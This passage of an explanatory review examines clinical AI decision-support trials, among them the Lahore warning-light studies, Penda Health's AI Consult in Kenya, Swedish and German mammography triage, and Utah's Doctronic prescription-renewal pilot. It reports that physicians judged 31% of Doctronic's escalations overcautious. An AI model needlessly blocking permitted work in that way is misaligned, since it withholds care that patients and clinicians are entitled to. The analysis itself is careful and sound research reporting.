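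The written explanations did improve the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could matter a good deal for second opinions, because a doctor who knows which of her answers are less reliable can ask a colleague about those. For laypeople, however, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

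Xu and colleagues also varied the order of advice. Once everyone had seen the same information, the order made no clear difference to accuracy in either experiment. They also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as the weak point in the physicians' resistance to AI errors. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, so 19 points is only three or four people. The abstract of the published version, on a Stanford University page, says only that having the AI go first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

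The measure of deference is doubtful. Each participant saw only two or three wrong answers from the AI, and a participant who didn't know what those photographs showed would count as deferential. This probably partly explains why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

### Why a fluent explanation doesn't reveal errors

In the skin study, one network made the diagnosis, and then a language model, GPT-4V, wrote a justification for it, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by writing that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign of melanoma.

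A layperson who sees in the photograph that the mole is lopsided has confirmed only that the feature is there, though she may feel that she has checked the diagnosis. To judge how strongly the feature suggests melanoma, she would need to know how often harmless moles look like this. Suppose that 80% of melanomas are lopsided, and so are 60% of the unusual moles that people mistake for them. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.3, so the observation hardly changes the odds of melanoma, even though it is true and sounds medical. A dermatologist who has seen many such moles would know this.

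Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often mentioned signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A reader who has been told to look for an irregular border may start to see one. With a heat map, she has to work out what the highlighted area means, while a written explanation includes that interpretation and leads her straight to the conclusion.

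A more useful explanation would include the evidence against the diagnosis. For the lopsided mole, it could mention that harmless moles are often lopsided too, and include a feature that distinguishes them from harmful ones. It could also include facts that the reader can check against the notes, as a doctor could have checked the electromyogram in the first Lahore trial.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

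*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that longer explanations do help doctors catch errors. In the experiment, 101 radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

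In the table, radiologists "followed" the AI if their diagnosis matched the AI's diagnosis or the first one on its list. The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was right or wrong.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
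| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. That may be true compared with the list, but radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the short format, which gave hardly any explanation. The main advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short format seems to have been that radiologists followed more of the correct diagnoses.

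GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. That one extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points separating the radiologists in those two groups. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists given the list did about as well as those given step-by-step reasoning (95.8% against 94.0%). That comparison leaves out the cases where the format was most likely to matter, so neither analysis settles whether the format itself made the difference.

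The most striking result is how readily readers followed the list when its first diagnosis was wrong, though the formats were wrong on partly different cases. In one case, a woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and more masses in her liver. The step-by-step version gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye, but the list offered metastatic carcinoma, three other conditions of the eye socket and sarcoidosis. A list of five can look complete, and a reader choosing among them may not think of a sixth. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research on decision diagrams in which people overlooked missing branches for much the same reason.

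A list of possible diagnoses is therefore a doubtful safeguard against anchoring, though doctors use such lists for that purpose. It would probably be safer if the doctor wrote her own list first and the system then showed her only what she left out.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that people should stop asking models for reasons at all. The reasoning a model shows may not describe how it reached its answer, but it resembles human deliberation and so encourages readers to treat the model as an authority. Consistent with this worry, the radiologists followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step reasoning was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%), so they can't have been checking the reasoning strictly.

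Still, the proposal goes too far. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were no more likely to accept wrong diagnoses than those who saw almost no reasoning. Even if the reasons don't describe the model's computation, a doctor can treat them as a list of claims to check.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

If explanations do little to reveal errors, a system could instead warn the doctor directly. The second Lahore trial, which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026, tested such warnings with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The task was much the same as in the first trial, but the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations each physician received.

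*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a general reminder together with a warning about the particular case. Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as well as a numerical rating for each recommendation, with a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models. Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations.

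According to the registered plan, the three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. They came from different model families, but one of them had also supplied the advice. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the first Lahore trial, though the two trials used different models. It is a good result for something that takes so few resources, but the interval also includes effects too small to matter.

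The treatment group got the accuracy figure, the light and the rating together, so the trial can't show which part worked. The light may account for most of the effect. ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests is probably much higher than the 50% it had in this trial, so seeing the test figure could even have made physicians more trusting. A trial with four groups, given the accuracy figure alone, the light and rating alone, both, or neither, would separate the effects. A fifth group with randomly colored lights would show whether the colors helped physicians find the errors or the lights just made them more careful in general.

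The average score also combines the sound recommendations with the flawed ones. If the warnings made no difference to the sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points, but a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would produce nearly the same average. In a hospital where 95% of recommendations are sound, the warnings would bring a small benefit if they left scores on the sound cases unchanged, but would do more harm than good if they lowered those scores by 5 points.

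### What a false green light might do

A green light on a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking. Suppose she normally catches half of an AI's wrong recommendations. With the lights, she catches 70% of those marked red or orange, but only 10% of those marked green. If 10 of every 100 wrong recommendations get a green light, she misses 36 of the 100 instead of 50. If 40 get one, she misses 54. With these invented numbers, the lights help only if fewer than a third of the wrong recommendations are marked green.

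The Lahore rule should keep false greens rare, since all three models must be completely confident. But most sound recommendations may then be orange, and a doctor who mostly sees orange will probably stop paying attention to it.

Averaging the ratings can also hide a useful warning. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three models rate a recommendation 95%, 95% and 70%, the average is nearly 87% and the light is orange. The third model may have been the only one to detect a mistake. Setting the color by the lowest rating would turn this light red, but would also cause more false alarms.

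The lights may also work less well on real errors than on planted ones. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was often rating a claim it would not have made. In a hospital, it would be rating its own mistakes, which it is more likely to rate as correct, and the other two models would probably make some of the same mistakes. A hospital that wants to use such a light should first test it on past cases where the AI was wrong and count how many get a green light.

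## Trials of AI that checks the clinician's work

Most of the experiments on wrong advice used written cases, so no patient's health depended on the answers. The largest studies of AI advice in live consultations come from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but have about three years of training. They diagnose and prescribe independently, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda gave them a tool called AI Consult, which comments on their notes during the visit.

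### An adviser that clinicians had to ask

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to have OpenAI's GPT-4o assess the case. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some of the staff they interviewed said it saved them from walking from room to room to find a colleague. Others used it only for complex cases and skipped it when they felt confident, so it couldn't catch mistakes they didn't suspect.

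Even clinicians who asked for advice often didn't act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had used the button to ask AI Consult for advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. In 362 visits, the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan although AI Consult had given helpful advice.

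The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits. Clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 of them (58%), but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. This difference probably reflects a reluctance to change plans more than poor judgment about advice. When the researchers looked again at the most serious cases, many involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "follow" advice like that by doing nothing, while following a correction means changing her plan.

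### Green, yellow and red

The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The clinician types into separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time she leaves a field, the record system sends GPT-4o what she has written so far, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of what should get each color. In about three seconds, the model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action.

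- Green means that the model has no concerns, and appears as a checkmark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient, and opens a window that she has to acknowledge before continuing.

After a red alert, she can still leave her plan as it is. If she changes it, the model checks the new version.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a visit in which the tool worked well. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

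Penda experimented with the timing of the alerts. It first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians also started ignoring red alerts when there were too many, so Penda kept the red alert for missing vital signs but became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history.

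### Fewer errors in the notes

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who worked at Penda and OpenAI, compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main period, which began in March, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%).

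The published figures imply that the physicians who rated the visits saw a treatment error in about 57% of those without AI Consult and 49% of those with it. These rates are very high, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Such disagreement makes the results noisier but shouldn't favor either group.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who starts recording follow-up instructions that she has always given will seem to make fewer errors, although her patients get the same care. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have produced this larger effect by adapting their notes to satisfy a language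 model. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The reduction in errors depended heavily on how Penda introduced the system, as well as on the model. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% less common with AI Consult, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and the rate was about the same for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the system faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and told clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with those of their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. A hospital that installed the same model without this effort might see little benefit. The typical visit took about three minutes longer with AI Consult.

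The alert colors were informative but far from reliable guides to treatment errors. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A clinician who assumed that a green checkmark meant her treatment plan had no errors would have been wrong about a third of the time, at least by these physicians' strict standards.

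Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of the patients.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that made a larger effort to follow up patients. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Ranji cited this Kenyan trial in reply to Emanuel.

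The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient returned with the original problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or experienced a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the reported events without knowing which group the clinician was in.

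Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients treated with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 treated without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

This can happen, for example, if one of two clinics has sicker patients and the AI reduces failures by a fifth at both.

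| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 20 failures in 500 (4%) | 10 failures in 200 (5%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 failures in 500 (0.8%) | 8 failures in 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 24 failures in 1,000 (2.4%) | 18 failures in 1,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does worse overall only because more of its patients attend the first clinic. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within each clinic.

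Something similar probably happened in the trial, because the researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group but only 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to have a treatment failure whichever clinician saw them, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is the better guide, though it depends on the statistical model being right.

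The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues write in their summary that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure", which is too strong a claim given these figures. Their other conclusion, that any benefit is probably modest, fits the figures better.

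The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. As in the 2025 study, some of the difference may reflect better writing rather than better care, especially since clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record.

Comparisons of particular actions give some reason for doubt. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with it and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and some of the groups were small. But spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with AI Consult, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, and better notes alone couldn't produce that saving.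 However, the researchers chose this comparison after the trial and looked at several types of medicine, so the saving may be a chance finding.

### A thousand red alerts

The trial's most direct evidence on how clinicians used the advice comes from the panel's review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

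That last number could include clinicians who followed bad advice as well as those who ignored good advice, since both responses would be unjustified. A diagram in the paper can be used to distinguish the two, because it traces the alerts from the quality of the advice to the clinician's response and then to the panel's verdict.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Advice rated safe | Advice rated neutral | Advice rated unsafe | Decisions the panel found unjustified |
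|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 532 | 25 | 16 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 206 | 9 | 17 | 214 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician departed from the advice. At least 634 of these were departures from advice that the panel had rated safe, even if every departure from neutral or unsafe advice was unjustified. Too much trust in AI Consult can therefore explain at most 15 of the 716, and almost all the rest look like under-reliance.

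Most of this under-reliance was partial, however. Clinicians completely disregarded safe advice in 206 of the 1,000 cases, and the panel found at most 18 of those decisions justified. In 573 cases, they followed some of AI Consult's suggestions and left out the rest. The panel accepted only 86 of these partial responses, although following part of the advice might be sensible when it is only mostly appropriate.

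Clinicians were also not very good at telling which advice to reject. They completely disregarded 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, so they were about 1.8 times as likely to reject advice when it was unsafe. In Gaube's experiment, this likelihood ratio was about 1.5 for non-radiologists and about 5 for radiologists. The 1.8 estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 42 pieces of unsafe advice.

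The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly, since it worked from records and could not ask them for their reasons. One clinician surveyed in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Clinicians might not record other reasons, such as a patient's refusal or a drug being out of stock. They also probably ignored some advice that was sound but unimportant, since "safe and appropriate" is a lower standard than "important". Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong.

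In the first weeks of the 2025 study of AI Consult, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the system had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because they did not yet appear reliably. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat also died in the group without AI Consult. The model had been running on that group's notes without showing clinicians its output, and it had flagged the need for a closer examination. Penda's reviewers thought that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. They found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm.

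### Why better decisions may not show up in two weeks

About 98% of the patients in the trial had no treatment failure, with or without AI Consult. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, so a telephone call two weeks later usually can't detect any effect of avoiding the mistake.

The 2025 results suggest how small the effect might be. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, failures would also fall by 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to between 17 and 18. Agweyu and colleagues had designed their trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. With the same allowance for patients who share a clinician, reliably detecting the smaller fall would require about 134,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000.

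The trial's estimate of a 23% reduction in the odds is larger than 13%, so part of that reduction may be luck. Another possible explanation is that AI Consult mainly prevents the more dangerous errors. In the 2025 study, diagnostic errors were about 31% less common with AI Consult in visits where a red alert about the diagnosis appeared.

Some benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Without the yellow alert, Njeri's patient would probably have recovered from his cold and been counted as a success, and his heart defect might not have been found until months later. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years.

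Patients' reactions can make better care look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently went elsewhere for the medicine they had expected. If a clinician decides against a needless antibiotic because of AI Consult, the patient may be less satisfied and more likely to visit another clinic, even though the decision was right.

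The trial may also have understated what AI Consult can do. Clinicians in the control group had probably learned from the first version, which was used in nearly half of Penda's visits by late 2024, and they shared clinics with colleagues who had the new version. Penda's standards were already fairly high, and the researchers added no incentives to follow the advice. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a small benefit to patients, though none of this shows that they did benefit. A small benefit could be worthwhile at 4 cents a visit.

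### Certified software that saved time

A European trial of a different product had almost the opposite results. Prof. Valmed, a language-model system for doctors, received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its sale for medical use. In the ALLIANCE trial, Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues tested it with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), each physician diagnosed three written cases of rare inflammatory diseases and could consult either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources.

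Both groups gave a diagnosis before and after looking for help, so the trial shows how much each kind of help added. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional resources. Physicians with Prof. Valmed averaged 94 seconds per case, while the others averaged 206 seconds.

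Prof. Valmed working alone was also right only 33.3% of the time, so it is not surprising that using it didn't improve accuracy. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students and three cases, students who could use ChatGPT-4o were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. The two trials had different participants and software, so comparing them can't show which product is better. Each trial also used only three cases, so the choice of cases could have made a large difference.

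Saving nearly two minutes per case is still useful if the doctor's answer is just as good. But the physicians who used Prof. Valmed were on average 57% confident in their diagnoses, and only a third of those diagnoses were right. The control group was overconfident too. An overconfident doctor is less likely to ask a colleague, and in cases this hard a specialist's opinion might well be worth more than the time saved.

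Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance on the software and little under-reliance, as in many of the laboratory experiments with wrong advice. At Penda, under-reliance was much more common. The difference may be due to what the advice required of clinicians. Most of the ALLIANCE physicians were outside their specialty and had no good answer of their own, so the software offered an answer they lacked. At Penda, acting on a red alert meant going back to change a plan the clinician had already made, often with a queue of patients waiting.

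## Systems in use that hand cases to a human

The clinicians at Penda and in the ALLIANCE trial decided every case themselves, and the software only provided comments. Some systems already in use do more. Breast-screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have used AI to sort scans by how much human attention they need, and a company in Utah hopes to renew prescriptions without a doctor unless its system refers the case to one.

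### One reader or two

In Sweden's MASAI trial, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It could remove the second reader, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

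Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). With AI, they also did 44% fewer readings, which implies that at most about one scan in eight got a second reader. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the programme recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it.

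The gain probably came from the marks, and perhaps also from radiologists looking harder at scans they knew had high scores, since using fewer readers can't by itself increase detection. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't show how many cancers two readers would have found if both had seen the marks.

The main worry about using a single reader is that more cancers will be missed and appear later. Doctors call a cancer that appears between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval,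 an 18% increase, is just within that limit. This is good evidence that the arrangement did not miss many more cancers, though it doesn't show that it missed fewer.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise is less impressive than it looks. The published rates fit a calculation that divides the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. By that method, the additional cancers radiologists found at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78% even if the interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000.

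With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

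A low score also doesn't guarantee that a woman is free of cancer. In Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening a score of 10, but gave that score to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Some interval cancers were probably too small to see at the time of the scan. The program and the radiologists may have missed others because their errors are correlated.

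### A "normal" tag and a safety net

Germany's PRAIM study used AI differently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a program made by the company Vara, where some of the researchers worked. It comments only on the scans at the two ends of its scale:

- It tags the least suspicious scans, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's list.
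- For the most suspicious 1.5%, it says nothing at first. If the radiologist clears the scan, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and she has to confirm or change her decision.
- It gives no opinion on the rest.

Two radiologists still read every scan. The alert, which Vara calls a safety net, doesn't affect a radiologist's first opinion, but the tag can because she sees it before she opens the scan.

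The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use Vara's viewer or their old one, so the study was not randomised. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used Vara's viewer. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

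The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to the old viewer for the rest, partly so they could enlarge all four images at once. This put too many healthy women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues discovered the problem during the study and had to replace their original analysis with one that adjusts for the tag and for which radiologists read the scan.

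| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More cancers were found in the AI group on either count, but the claim that this required no extra recalls is less certain because it depends entirely on the adjustment. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. As in Sweden, some of the gain could be overdiagnosis. The study had no results on interval cancers, which take two to three years to collect.

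Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group. More than a third of these recalled women had cancer, compared with about one in seven of all women recalled in that group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That is probably too strong, because the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

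### What the normal tag costs

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. The tag is meant to save time, but it could also make them careless. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the program had also classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group's tagged scans instead of 20.

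The difference could have arisen by chance, or because radiologists who doubted a tag switched to the other viewer. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found far more.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, and the programme would have recalled 15% fewer women than without AI. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, slightly below the observed increase of 17.6%.

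The earlier cost rule gives a way to judge this. Finding one cancer among the tagged scans took about 7,700 scans, each read by two radiologists. At an average of 39 seconds per reading, that is roughly 170 hours of their time, and about 94 women who did not have cancer were also recalled. A programme short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere. But a woman whose cancer no one looked for may not accept that reasoning, and the researchers say the risks and legal consequences would need to be weighed before such a change.

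The Swedish and German rules both depend on a given score meaning the same thing over time. Researchers ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that its scores had shifted from those in the older data and that the threshold needed recalibrating. In a programme that left tagged scans unread, a shift like that could go unnoticed until the missed cancers appeared as interval cancers.

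### Eye screening without a reader

The autonomous eye-screening system mentioned at the start already does the first reading alone for some patients with diabetes. It has a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It refers patients who show signs of disease and reports when an image is unusable.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have eye disease that needs a specialist. The system refers 87 of them, along with about 84 healthy people. An eye specialist then examines all 171, so the false alarms take some time and cause some worry but do little lasting harm. The 13 patients it misses go home, and no human looks at their eyes until the next screening. This kind of deferral lets a human correct false alarms but not missed cases. It is easier to defend for a disease that develops slowly, when patients come back every year, than for chest pain.

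Reporting an unusable image is the simplest form of abstention, because a system can recognize a blurred or dark photograph much more easily than it can recognize that its own reading of a clear one is wrong. A clinic should still ask how often this happens. If the system rejected a fifth of its images, the clinic would have to rephotograph or refer 200 of every 1,000 patients.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

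In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state can waive some of its laws for promising AI products, and it did so here because prescribing normally requires a licence. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

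In Utah's pilot program, an AI system that refills chronic prescriptions verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to continue the drug, and passes uncertain cases to a doctor (Medical Economics, *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program*, 2026). The state planned to loosen supervision in three phases. According to Healthesystems, doctors review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can send any of them to a Doctronic doctor.

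One objection to Doctronic's approach is that models are poor at identifying which cases to refer to a human. In the benchmark tests of abstention, they rarely declined the questions they should have. If the Utah system had the same weakness, the third phase would remove the doctors who now catch its mistakes.

The first five months of results are the best answer so far. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before deciding on the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. The figures below apply these rates to 1,000 requests.

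| | Doctor saw a need for human review or more information | Doctor saw no such need |
|---|---|---|
| System escalated | 193 | 87 |
| System recommended renewal | 65 | 655 |

The system therefore escalated about 75% of the cases that needed it and 12% of those that didn't. This gives an escalation a likelihood ratio of about 6, far higher than most of the signs of doubt discussed earlier. One reason may be that the task is easier. Checking whether a patient on a blood pressure drug is overdue for a kidney test mostly means following a rule, which the system can do without estimating its own reliability.

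But doctors wanted to know more before approving 65 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 1 in 11. Without their review, these renewals would have gone out. Most would probably have done no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which describes the pilot after about three months, says that Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements it had reported as none, minor or minor-to-moderate.

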